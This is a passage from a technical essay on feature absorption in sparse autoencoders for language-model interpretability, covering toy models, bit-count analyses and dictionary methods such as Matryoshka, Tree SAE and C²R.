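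The researchers then tested whether the network gets the first letter of "short" from latent 1085. Their prompts listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the network had to supply. They measured the difference between the network's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other 25. They ran the activations through the autoencoder, added back the reconstruction error so that the activations were unchanged, and then set one latent at a time to zero. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced the difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5.

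Latent 1085 might have mattered for some reason unrelated to the letter. To check, the researchers removed only the component of its direction along the probe's "starts with S" direction and repeated the test. Setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the network was using the absorbed component, at least for this word.

That component is only a small part of latent 1085's direction. The latent's cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the letter's direction. In the toy model, where the two features are equally strong, the cosine similarity is 0.71.

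Absorption saves a larger share of the L1 penalty when the absorbed component is small. If the rest of latent 1085's direction represents the word itself, the word's feature is about eight times as strong as the letter's. With perpendicular directions, full absorption then saves 94% of what the letter's own latent would add to the penalty, compared with 59% in the toy model, because a strong specific latent can take on a weak general direction with almost no increase in its own amplitude.

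### How often absorption happens

To measure absorption across many dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues used the following test for each letter:

1. Find the latents that represent the letter, including the parts of any split such as the one between upper-case and lower-case "L".
2. Collect the tokens on which all these latents stay silent but the probe correctly recognizes the letter.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the network's answer on those tokens.
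4. Count an absorption if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, but report that a wide range of values would work about equally well.

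"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 and some trained for the paper on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers.

The test probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction and cases where the general latent still fires weakly (partial absorption). It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2. By about layer 18, the network has copied the letter to the position where it predicts the answer, so changes at the original word no longer affect it.

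A higher L0 reduces absorption but causes other errors. At a low L0, letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while at a high L0 they had the opposite problem. No latent matched the probe. No single setting of the penalty gives clean latents for the whole alphabet, because the best L0 differed between letters, and a rare letter such as "z" did best at the lowest L0.

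The researchers also tried to change the network's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on one for another letter. This worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would explain such failures, since switching off a latent that is already off does nothing, but they didn't test this explanation.

### Counting the bits

L0 and the L1 norm both favour absorption. A count of all the bits could have given a different answer, but at the rates of the toy model it doesn't:

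| | Both latents fire | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate of the general latent | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Firing rate of the specific latent | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Joint coding, bits per input | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Separate coding, bits per input | 1.098 | 1.008 |
| Separate coding with 7-bit amplitudes | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Directions in the dictionary | 2 | 2 |

(The table covers only the general and specific latents, since the other two are the same in both codes.)

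With joint coding, the description length is the same with or without absorption, since absorption only relabels the same three cases: neither feature (75% of inputs), the general feature alone (20%) and both (5%). Without absorption, coding the two latents separately wastes 0.106 bits, because the specific latent's activity already implies the general one's. With absorption, the latents never fire together, which is also a form of dependence but wastes only 0.017 bits.

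If the two features were independent, as in the first experiment, two separate latents would also take 1.098 bits, but joint coding would take just as many, so no bits would be wasted. Absorption saves bits only because the hierarchy makes the general latent partly redundant.

The result holds for any hierarchy whose general feature is present at most half the time. Let the general feature occur with probability $p$ and the specific one with probability $q > 0$. Separate coding then takes

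$$H(p) + H(q) \qquad\text{or}\qquad H(p-q) + H(q)$$

bits without and with absorption. The specific latent fires equally often in both codes, so only the general latent matters. The entropy $H$ rises steadily from probability 0 to probability ½. If $p \le \tfrac12$, then $H(p-q) < H(p)$, and absorption gives the shorter description.

For $p > \tfrac12$, absorption gives a shorter code exactly when $p - q < 1 - p$, because $H(p) = H(1-p)$. The unabsorbed code is therefore shorter only if the general feature occurs without the specific one more often than it is absent. For example, with $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.1$, the general latent takes 0.971 bits if it fires on every instance of the general feature and 1 bit if it doesn't fire when the specific feature is present. This exception nearly disappears when the code also has to include amplitudes. At 7 bits per amplitude, absorption gives a shorter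 code whenever the general feature is present on less than 99.2% of inputs.

This makes absorption easier to justify than a composed latent. A latent for "red triangle" has to occur often enough to make up for the bits of an additional direction. The dictionary needs a latent for "short" anyway, to represent the word itself, so letting it absorb the letter adds nothing to the dictionary. For a rare specific feature, each occurrence saves about

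$$\log_2\frac{1-p}{p} + B$$

bits, where $B$ is the number of bits per amplitude. If 7% of tokens start with "S", every "short" saves about 10.7 bits, starting with the first one. This fits the finding that wider dictionaries have more absorption, since they have more latents for single words, and each of these can absorb a letter.

The savings grow as more specific latents absorb the general one. Suppose that five specific features, each present on 5% of inputs, never occur together and make up all the cases of a general feature present on 25%. Without absorption, coding each latent separately takes 2.24 bits. As each specific latent absorbs the general direction, the general latent's rate falls from 25% to 20%, then 15%, and finally to zero. The code then takes 1.43 bits, and the general latent never fires, so dropping it from the dictionary reduces the dictionary cost too. At this point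 absorption has become feature splitting.

### When the strengths vary

These savings assume that the general and specific features keep a fixed ratio of strengths. If the ratio varies, full absorption leaves an error in the general direction. Correcting this error whenever the specific latent fires takes as many bits as absorption saved on the amplitude, so at the toy model's rates absorption saves only the 0.09 bits for the names. Some rules, such as that of Fel and colleagues, encode the error without regard to which latent is active. Under such a rule, the correction can take far more bits than absorption saves, as it did for "red triangle".

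Partial absorption lowers the L1 penalty but saves no bits as long as both latents fire, because their firing rates stay the same and the sender still has to transmit two amplitudes. The general latent's amplitude also becomes harder to encode, because it is near 1 without the specific feature and near 0.2 with it. In the experiment with a variance of 0.1, this roughly doubles the variance of the amplitude, which adds about half a bit each time the general latent fires. Training for the shortest description should therefore produce less partial absorption than training with an L1 penalty.

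Clean latents compare less well when the specific feature sometimes occurs without the general one. The dictionary can then have one latent for the general feature alone, one for both together and one for the 5% of exceptions. If the general feature still occurs on 25% of inputs, separate coding takes 1.028 bits for these three latents, compared with 1.098 for the two clean ones. With plenty of data, the third direction adds almost nothing to the description length per input.

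With separate coding and fixed strengths, description length doesn't favour a general latent without holes. Joint coding gives the absorbed and unabsorbed pairs equal code lengths. A tree code, which encodes the specific latent's state only when the general latent is active, also removes the redundancy from the unabsorbed pair's code.

### A better solution or a trap

The calculations above compare finished codes, whereas the toy model and the "short" example show what training produced. Training could produce absorption because it gets stuck before it finds something better, in which case a better training method could help. Or training could produce absorption because absorption has a lower loss, in which case only a different objective or a different form of dictionary can prevent it.

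Dorrell's condition for a local minimum of the L1 loss supports the view that absorption has the lower loss. For two latents at an angle $\theta$, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of values that $u_s$ takes on inputs where the general latent is inactive. As before, $u_s$ is the specific latent's amplitude divided by its mean, minus 1. If each latent fires on every instance of its feature, the specific latent never fires when the general one is inactive, so $u_s$ is always $-1$ on those inputs. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so two latents with different directions fail it.

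After full absorption, the specific latent fires only when the general one is inactive. In the toy model, $u_s$ then ranges from $-1$ to 19 on those inputs, and the pair passes. Dorrell states more generally that an optimal latent never turns on only while another one is active. A small step from the clean pair towards absorption therefore lowers the loss, so the clean pair is not even a local minimum. This result applies to optima with the best possible amplitudes, which a trained encoder may not reach.

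Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead describe absorption as a trap. They study partial minima, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss. For the encoder, they consider only changes that leave each latent responding to the same features. Changing both together might still lower the loss, so a partial minimum need not be a local minimum.

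Their analysis covers data so sparse that the loss is close to a sum over features, each treated as if it occurred alone. They consider assignments of every feature to exactly one latent, with at least one latent responding to several features. They prove that any such assignment has a partial minimum with a loss above zero if some encoder can produce it. For example, with two perpendicular features, one latent can respond to both and add their average while the other latent never fires.

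They then apply this to hierarchies. They prove that if an encoder can have one latent for each family of concepts, such as all breeds of dog, then an encoder can also have one latent for some single member, say the Border Collie, and another for the remaining breeds. The second is a "dog" latent with a hole in it, and by the first theorem such an encoder can be a partial minimum if some latent still responds to several features.

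The theorems show that such points exist, but not how often training ends up at one. They also don't cover the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, where the general feature has its own direction. In that model the specific feature never occurs alone, so it would have no weight in the simplified loss. Absorption there also reconstructs the data perfectly with a lower penalty than the clean latents, whereas the partial minima of Tang and colleagues have a positive reconstruction error.

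Tang and colleagues have some evidence that training gets stuck. When they reset the latents that never fired in an autoencoder with 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower than without the reset. This supports that explanation of dead latents, but they didn't measure whether the reset reduced absorption.

### The boundary between "fruit" and "apple"

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive an exact boundary for what they call absorption, but they mean a different phenomenon. They consider a family such as fruit, whose members include apple, banana and pear. Each member has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is shared by the family, $r_i$ is specific to the member and $\alpha$ is the strength of $r_i$ relative to $v$. The vectors $v$ and $r_i$ are all perpendicular to one another and have length 1. If $k$ members are present at once, the activation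 is $kv$ plus $\alpha r_i$ for each of them.

One latent per member reconstructs this exactly with $k$ active latents. If each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, the total is $\lambda k$. A single "fruit" latent adds only one $\lambda$ but misses the members' own directions, which leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The "fruit" latent has the lower loss when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, which gives

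$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is 0.5 for two members and 0.33 for four. It approaches 0.25 as $k$ grows.

In this account, absorption means that the specific latents disappear into a general one, whereas for Chanin and colleagues the specific latent survives and takes over the general direction. *HiPACE* says in an appendix that the boundary doesn't predict absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense. Each member's latent adds $v + \alpha r_i$, so it already combines the general and specific directions, as the "short" latent does. Also, a token can't be two words at once, so $k$ is 1 for words and their first letters. At $k = 1$, the general latent alone is never the better choice, however large the penalty.

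The boundary is more relevant to feature splitting, because it shows when a dictionary should stop at "fruit". A compositional dictionary, with one latent for $v$ and one for each $r_i$, needs $k+1$ active latents, always one more than a code that uses the members' own latents. Omitting some of the $r_i$ doesn't help, because such a mixed code never beats both of the other codes at once. So reusable parts are never the best choice in this model under an L0 penalty.

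Zhang and colleagues calculated the losses of the two codes in 30 synthetic settings and found the switch within about 5% of the predicted value. This tests the formula but doesn't show whether training follows it. When they trained TopK autoencoders, the switch came close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the dictionaries kept a general latent alongside specific ones.

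The evidence from a real network is weaker. In a preregistered test on Pythia-160m, a small language model, the researchers found a correlation of +0.41, where their theory required −0.6 or lower. They traced this to the effect of family size and developed another measure, which compares how closely the dictionary's directions match the family's direction and those of its members. On families they had not used to develop it, this measure gave correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 at two layers, after they controlled for family size. But with size controlled, the predicted boundary varies mainly with how much the members differ from each other. The correlations therefore show that dictionaries reflect this difference, but only weakly support the exact formula.

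### Many nested features at once

The toy model has few features and plenty of dimensions to represent them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested a harder case, with 256 features in 64 dimensions. The features formed 128 pairs. A chosen share of the pairs were nested, meaning that one feature, the specific one, occurred only together with the other. Each feature occurred on one input in 32, except the specific feature of a nested pair, which occurred on one in 1,024. Feature strengths varied between 1 and 2.

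The experiment follows a protocol from MAIS, a research agenda by Lionel Levine. Plascencia reports that the agenda contains a proof about two nested features: the best dictionary has one latent for the general feature and one for the joint direction, which is full absorption. The proof applies to exact sparse coding, which chooses the best amplitudes for each input without an encoder.

In 200 runs under the full protocol, no trained autoencoder recovered all the features, and none had a latent that clearly merged two of them, even when every pair was nested. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method gave the same result. The reconstructions were almost perfect, but most latents pointed far from any true feature. In the full-protocol runs, the codes had 12 to 28 times as many active latents as there were features present. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase. Training for twice as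 long in one setting barely changed the outcome. Doubling the dictionary to 512 latents helped more, but only 3.6% of the features then had a matching latent.

The share of nested pairs had almost no effect. The latents were too far from the features for absorption in the usual sense to occur, so this result doesn't show that hierarchy is harmless. Nesting also made the specific features rarer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of nesting from the effect of rarity. The test for merging counts only clear mixtures, in which the latent's cosine similarity to each feature is at most 0.9. If the rest of latent 1085's direction is a single feature for the word "short", the latent's similarity to that feature is about 0.99, so the test would not count it as merged.

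Plascencia notes that the absence of merging doesn't prove that training missed the optimum of its objective. The proof covers two features and exact amplitudes, while the experiment had 256 features and an ordinary encoder. The experiment also had many more features present at once than the toy model of Chanin and colleagues. An average input contained about eight features without nesting and four when every pair was nested, compared with fewer than one in the toy model.

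A bit count separates the codes much more clearly than their reconstruction errors do. In the setting where the latents came closest to the true features, half of the pairs were nested and each input contained about six features, but 115 of the 256 latents were active. With 7 bits per amplitude and separate coding, the learned code takes about 1,060 bits per input, compared with about 82 for the true features and 512 for the 64 numbers of the raw activation, sent with their signs at the same precision. The learned code's figure may be lower, because rounding would remove some very small amplitudes. Absorption in all 64 nested pairs would save only another 0.3 bits on the names, so in this setting it matters far less than whether training finds the features.

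## Codes that send the specific only after the general

When latents are coded separately, absorption shortens the message by leaving a hole in the general latent, which removes most of the repetition between the general and specific latents. A sender can also remove this repetition without a hole by ordering the message better.

### Animals and birds

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with the features "animal" and "bird". They expect a conventional autoencoder to have one latent for birds and one for generic animals, meaning animals that aren't birds. This is full absorption, since the "bird" latent also has to add the "animal" direction. In their alternative, a tree code, the "animal" latent fires on every animal. The sender transmits its state first, and transmits the state of "bird" only if "animal" is active. If animals occur with probability $p_A$ and birds with probability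 $p_B$, the two codes take

$$H(p_A - p_B) + H(p_B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_{B|A})$$

bits per input, where $p_{B|A} = p_B/p_A$ is the share of animals that are birds. The paper states that the tree code always takes fewer bits. For a single pair this is correct. Each input contains no animal, a generic animal or a bird, and the second expression is exactly the entropy of these three cases, so no code can be shorter on average, and coding two exclusive latents separately always takes slightly more.

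At the rates from the toy model of absorption, with the general feature on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, the totals are:

| Latents | How the sender codes them | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| "animal", "bird" | separately | 1.098 |
| "animal", "bird" | tree code | 0.992 |
| "generic animal", "bird" | separately | 1.008 |
| "generic animal", "bird" | jointly | 0.992 |

The paper compares the second row with the third, so both the latents and the coder change. If the sender codes each pair jointly, the two pairs take the same number of bits, as the relabelling argument implies. A simple joint code is enough for the absorbed pair. The sender transmits "generic animal" first, and "bird" only if "generic animal" is inactive, which takes $H(0.2) + 0.8\,H(0.0625) \approx 0.992$ bits. The tree code's advantage therefore comes from the coder, not the latents.

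The tree code's advantage over the absorbed pair is also small, at 0.016 bits per input, and it shrinks quickly for rare features. If generic animals occur on 1% of inputs, the tree code saves only about 0.015 bits per bird. It matters more for the clean pair, because naming the active latents is then no longer a reason to prefer the hole.

### More than one kind of animal

The claim that the tree code is always shorter fails when a general latent has several specific ones below it. Ayonrinde and colleagues charge each specific latent its own entropy given that the general latent is active, so the sender still codes the specific latents separately from each other. Suppose that animals occur on 25% of inputs, and that birds, fish and other kinds each occur on 5% and never together:

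| Kinds with their own latent | Absorbed latents, coded separately | Tree code | Joint coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.008 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| 2 | 1.183 | 1.172 | 1.154 |
| 3 | 1.328 | 1.353 | 1.292 |
| 5 | 1.432 | 1.714 | 1.392 |

With three kinds, the tree code is already longer than the code with holes. With five, the kinds cover all the animals, so the absorbed "animal" latent never fires, but the tree code still has to send whether "animal" is on. The tree code also wastes bits by sending "not a fish" for every bird, even though a bird is never a fish. Naming the kind in one step avoids this waste and takes only the bits in the last column.

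Mutually exclusive kinds seem common in practice. In the trained dictionaries of *Tree SAE*, latents with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time.

### The second amplitude

So far the latents have been either on or off. If active latents also have amplitudes, the tree code sends two amplitudes for every bird, while the absorbed pair sends one. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that L0 is higher for the tree code and give it as $p_A + p_{B|A}$. The expected count is actually $p_A + p_B$, because $p_{B|A}$ is the rate of birds among animals, not among all inputs. At the rates above, their formula gives 0.45 and the correct one gives 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the absorbed pair.

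At 7 bits per amplitude, the tree code's second amplitude on 5% of inputs adds 0.35 bits, about 20 times what the code saves on the names. The tree code takes 3.09 bits in total, and the absorbed pair takes 2.76. The tree code would be shorter only if an amplitude took less than a third of a bit.

This comparison assumes that the second amplitude gives the receiver no useful information and that the sender transmits it anyway. If the two amplitudes have a fixed ratio, the receiver can calculate the second from the first, which removes the 0.35 bits. But the paper's code uses only whether "animal" is active, so the sender would need an additional rule for predicting amplitudes. If the amplitudes vary independently and the receiver needs both, correcting the error cancels the absorbed pair's saving on amplitudes, and the tree code is again shorter by at least the original 0.016 bits.

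### Nested dictionaries

A sender can use the tree code only if the general latent fires whenever a more specific one does. If the "animal" latent doesn't fire on birds, the sender never sends "bird". Ordinary training tends to produce such gaps, so the tree code needs a dictionary trained differently.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the loss so that general latents have to work without the specific ones. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last being the full width. Training then minimizes

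$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_j} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_j}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ latents alone. The last term is a standard one that keeps latents from falling permanently silent. The smaller dictionaries sit inside the larger ones like Russian dolls, hence the name. A latent near the front takes part in every reconstruction, so it has to be useful on many inputs, while a latent at the back only has to improve on what the earlier ones have left.

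An example with two latents and nested dictionaries of sizes 1 and 2 shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the "animal" latent comes first, and the animal and bird features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. On a bird, a clean "animal" latent alone reconstructs the animal part, leaving a squared error of 1. An absorbed "animal" latent doesn't fire on birds, so it reconstructs nothing and leaves an error of 2. The full dictionary is exact in both cases. If birds appear in 5% of inputs, the average error of the size-1 dictionary is 0.05 for the clean pair and 0.10 for the absorbed pair. The absorbed pair still has the lower sparsity penalty, so training favours the clean pair only if that penalty is weak enough.

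By the same calculation, tilting the general latent's direction about 7° towards "bird" does slightly better than the clean pair, lowering the error from 0.05 to 0.044. The latent's reconstruction of every animal then includes a little of "bird", which lowers the error of the one-latent dictionary on birds. This is a mild form of feature hedging, so the nested loss removes a large hole in the general latent's firing but introduces a small mixture of features in its direction.

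Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on a toy model with a tree of on-off features in 20 dimensions, using 20 latents. In the ordinary autoencoder, general latents did not fire whenever a more specific one did. In the Matryoshka autoencoder they still fired, and each latent's direction closely matched one feature, with only small similarities to others. The tilt may account for some of these similarities.

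The larger test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The baseline was a BatchTopK autoencoder of the same width. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate for first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the baseline, and a letter took one latent on average instead of three. The reconstruction explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72%. At higher L0, the network predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction. Training took about 50% longer.

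The loss in accuracy seems inherent to the method. When the researchers gave the small dictionaries less weight, the network's predictions matched those of the baseline, but absorption increased. An ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder is the extreme case of this weighting, since it has only one dictionary.

Bussmann and colleagues measured overlap between latents by averaging the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and that of its most similar neighbour. The average was substantially lower for the Matryoshka latents than for the baseline. In a separate comparison with up to 36,864 latents, they also trained meta-autoencoders on the directions. At the largest width, the meta-autoencoders explained 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka directions and 55% of the variance of the baseline directions, so the Matryoshka directions share fewer parts, though still many. *Attribution-Guided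 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* warns that nested latents can remain redundant or composed, and that the loss does not make separate training runs find the same general latents.

### A tree inside the dictionary

Matryoshka training orders latents but doesn't link specific latents to general ones, and a tree code needs these links. Earlier work looked for them after training by checking coverage, the share of a specific latent's firings on which a candidate parent is also active. *Tree SAE* finds that high coverage is not enough to establish a link. One latent with no recognizable meaning fired on 20% of tokens, and so had perfect coverage of many others. Another fired on time words such as "today" and "morning" but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", which made a latent for political words look like its child.

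The paper therefore adds a reconstruction condition. Let $d_p$ and $d_c$ be the directions of the parent and the child, and let $d_c^*$ be the direction of the child's concept, estimated with a linear probe trained to detect when the child fires. The pair's score is

$$\min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

A high score requires both latents to point partly towards the concept. The political latent does not score highly because the time latent adds almost nothing to the representation of "Republican".

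*Tree SAE* then builds both conditions into training:

1. Divide the latents into layers, and give each latent a parent in an earlier layer. Latents without a real parent belong to an imaginary root that is always active.
2. Compute the amplitudes as usual, but set a latent to zero if its parent is silent.
3. Reconstruct the activation from the first layer, then from the first two, and so on, and add up the errors.
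4. From time to time, move latents that have stopped firing to parents that are active often or whose inputs have large errors.

Step 2 guarantees full coverage, so the tree code loses nothing on such a dictionary. It also prevents a child from creating a hole in its own parent. It doesn't prevent absorption elsewhere, since a latent for "short" that belongs to the root could still carry the "starts with S" direction. It also doesn't require the parent to fire strongly. If partial absorption leaves the parent barely active, the parent still opens the gate, and the sender still has to transmit its amplitude.

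Step 3 is the nested loss again, and it is meant to enforce the reconstruction condition. The paper proves a result for one parent, one child and one concept. If the two directions are perpendicular and the amplitudes are the best possible, the loss is

$$2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2$$

where $S_p$ and $S_c$ are the cosine similarities of the parent and the child with the concept. An irrelevant parent gives a loss of at least 1, so the nested loss rules it out, whereas the ordinary loss would not. But the minimum is at $S_p = 1$ and $S_c = 0$, where the parent represents the child's concept by itself and the score is zero. The paper allows for this outcome. In a real dictionary, a parent has to serve several children, which presumably keeps it general, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

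The experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 with 24,576 latents and L0 between 32 and 80. The tree autoencoder had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka training, and clearly less than a TopK autoencoder. Its overlap was slightly higher than Matryoshka's but far below TopK's. Surprisingly, it also reconstructed the activations better than both. The gate may help by letting the encoder test both the parent's condition and the child's, while an ordinary latent tests only one. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which are also designed to capture hierarchies, reconstructed best of all but had more absorption than TopK.

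The main drawback is that many latents never fire, because a child latent can't be trained while its parent is inactive. The paper suggests a softer gate as a remedy.

### Penalizing latents that point the same way

*C²R*, the method of Jin and colleagues, uses neither nesting nor a tree. It adds a penalty to an ordinary autoencoder for each latent $i$ and its nearest neighbour $j$ in direction:

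$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j\rVert_2\big)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the directions of latents $i$ and $j$, with negative values set to zero, and $Z_i$ lists the amplitudes of latent $i$ over a batch of inputs. Perpendicular latents incur no penalty. Absorption makes the specific latent's direction similar to the general one's, so it incurs a penalty that the L1 norm of a single input would not impose.

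The paper proves that the sum of norms discourages absorption once the absorbed share $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold, and argues that this threshold is close to zero in practice, citing the toy-model rates of 25% and 5%. With equal strengths, however, those rates give a threshold of one third, below which the sum of norms encourages more absorption. Any further reduction in the threshold must come from the factor $\rho_{ij}^2$. In trained dictionaries the threshold was typically about 0.1, and 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs were above their own threshold.

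Jin and colleagues trained five autoencoders of each kind on Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The table includes the averages for each kind alongside the other results. Their reconstruction score measures how well the network still predicts when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and the best possible score is 1.

| Dictionary | L0 | Absorption | Overlap | Reconstruction |
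|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK (Bussmann and colleagues) | 40 | 0.49 | higher | 72% of variance |
| Matryoshka (Bussmann and colleagues) | 40 | 0.05 | lower | 70% of variance |
| BatchTopK (Jin and colleagues) | 100 | 0.191 | 0.333 | score 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka (Jin and colleagues) | 100 | 0.036 | 0.187 | score 0.9597 |
| *C²R* (Jin and colleagues) | 100 | 0.066 | 0.099 | score 0.9628 |
| *Tree SAE*, relative to TopK | 32–80 | lower | much lower | better |

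The paper states in one passage that *C²R* has the best absorption in this comparison, but Matryoshka has a lower absorption rate. *C²R* has the lowest overlap, but its penalty targets overlap directly, so its low overlap is weaker evidence of cleaner latents than the drop in absorption.

### What the figures imply about bits

None of these three papers measures description length, but their published figures allow rough comparisons because each method has the same width and L0 as its baseline. The upper bound used earlier depends only on width, L0 and the bits per amplitude, so it is the same for a method and its baseline. For Gemma 2 at an L0 of 40, it is $40 \times (7 + 16) = 920$ bits per token with or without nesting. Any difference in description length has to come from the error, unequal firing rates or dependence between latents.

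Matryoshka autoencoders have clean latents but reconstruct less accurately, leaving 30% of the variance unexplained instead of 28%. The extra error adds about 115 bits per token to the description length if it is spread evenly and the receiver needs all 2,304 directions corrected, but adds nothing if the tolerance is loose enough to accept both reconstructions.

Filling the holes themselves should take fewer bits than that, at least for first letters. Each token starts with only one letter, so reducing the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 activates a letter latent on roughly another 44% of tokens. At 23 bits per active latent, this is about 10 bits per token, or 1% of the total. Since L0 is fixed, these letter latents replace other active latents. Nobody has counted the holes for all the other general features, and filling those may take many more bits.

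*Tree SAE* offers the best case for general latents without holes. Its error is lower than TopK's at equal width and L0, so its description is shorter under any rule that uses only width, L0 and error. The links between latents add almost nothing to the length of the dictionary, because naming a parent takes at most 14.6 bits, compared with the roughly 10,800 bits given earlier for a direction in GPT-2.

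The tree could also reduce the number of bits needed to name the active latents. In the four-layer version with an L0 of 32, training allots 21 active latents to a first layer of 1,536, and 5, 4 and 2 to layers of 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752. Naming 32 latents out of 24,576 takes 349 bits without using the layers and about 282 layer by layer. The sender can save more by considering only latents whose parents are active. If that leaves a tenth of the candidates, each of the 11 latents in the later layers takes 3.3 fewer bits, which saves about 37 bits in total. The paper doesn't report how many candidates remain on a typical token. These savings don't measure the tree's advantage over a TopK autoencoder, because TopK latents also fire at unequal rates that a sender could use to shorten the code.

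The reconstruction scores of *C²R* and the baseline are equal within the uncertainty of the five runs, and the upper bound is 2,300 bits for both. The drop in absorption from 0.191 to 0.066 therefore did not measurably harm the network's predictions, but determining which description is shorter would require the firing rates and rounded amplitudes of all the latents, measured at equal squared error.

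## Whether the shortest code is the one the network uses

The comparisons so far have treated shorter descriptions as better. Researchers also want latents that a person can read one at a time and that match what the network computes with, and a low bit count does not guarantee either property.

### Short codes that nobody can read

If nothing restricts the code, compressing a message makes it harder to read. Whenever the receiver could predict one part of the message from the rest, the sender could have saved bits, so a message of minimum length looks like a series of fair coin tosses. No single bit of a compressed computer file means anything by itself. Similarly, in the binary numbering of the 15 coloured shapes, "the second digit is 1" picked out an arbitrary set.

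Ayonrinde and colleagues accept this. They want explanations to be short and also understandable to people, so they separately require independent additivity. They therefore use readability to restrict which codes are allowed, and use compression only to choose among those that remain.

A linear decoder sums the latents' vectors, but this doesn't guarantee that their meanings combine in the same way. A person who has labelled one latent "shovel" and another "yellow" expects both to fire on a yellow shovel, but they may not.

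### Adding an adjective to a noun

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this expectation in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, first on synthetic activations built from 70 known features. In sufficiently wide autoencoders, the latents that fired on two features together closely matched those that fired on either feature alone, as the simple view predicts.

Language models behaved differently. The researchers built 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a bare noun and adding up to five compatible adjectives, and placed every phrase in the sentence "This is a ...". They then compared the latents that fired on the noun itself. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active for the bare noun stopped firing once it had adjectives. The loss grew with each adjective, and often with layer depth. The trend was broadly the same in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

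Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause of these losses. A latent for yellow tools could keep the one for shovels from firing, but Matryoshka dictionaries, which reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same way. They also think interference between overlapping directions is too weak to explain the losses. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. For about 80% of these, the encoder's value at the noun was close to the firing threshold or to zero, not strongly negative, which suggests that the signal had faded rather than been suppressed.

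Some of the losses may be correct. The word before "shovel" changes from "a" to "yellow", so a latent for nouns that directly follow an article ought to switch off. The test also counts a faint latent as much as a strong one, so the reconstruction may change less than the percentages suggest. (A TopK autoencoder can't pass the test at all, because each new latent pushes out another.)

Even so, the result weakens the case for reading latents one at a time. An active "shovel" latent may still mean "shovel", but an inactive one doesn't mean that there is no shovel. Absorption causes the same problem when a general latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover, but here such failures are much more common than one would expect with Matryoshka training.

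Bolik and colleagues measured how similar two words are by the overlap between the active latents in their sparse codes. This recovered human categories, such as birds, no more reliably than comparing raw activations did. It was also almost unrelated to how typical of the category people find each member, such as a robin or a penguin.

### What the activations leave out

A code can be short and readable and still divide the activations differently from how the network does. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post written at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the activations", which describe one layer's activations in as few bits as possible, from "features of the model", which make the graph of causal connections between layers as simple as possible, with the fewest edges.

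In one example, a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, although every point $(x, y)$ in the data lies on the same complicated curve. The shortest code for the activations would send a position along the curve, which takes one number instead of two, but the network never uses the curve.

In another example, ten neurons receive a number $x$, and the next layer combines their outputs into an approximation of $x^2$. The activations depend only on $x$, so a short code for them can send $x$, including its sign, which the next layer doesn't need. The weighted sum that gives $x^2$ doesn't stand out in the activations, because it is special only in being read by the next layer. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* adds that the features a network computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. Here, $x^2$ alone could not reconstruct the outputs of all ten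 neurons.

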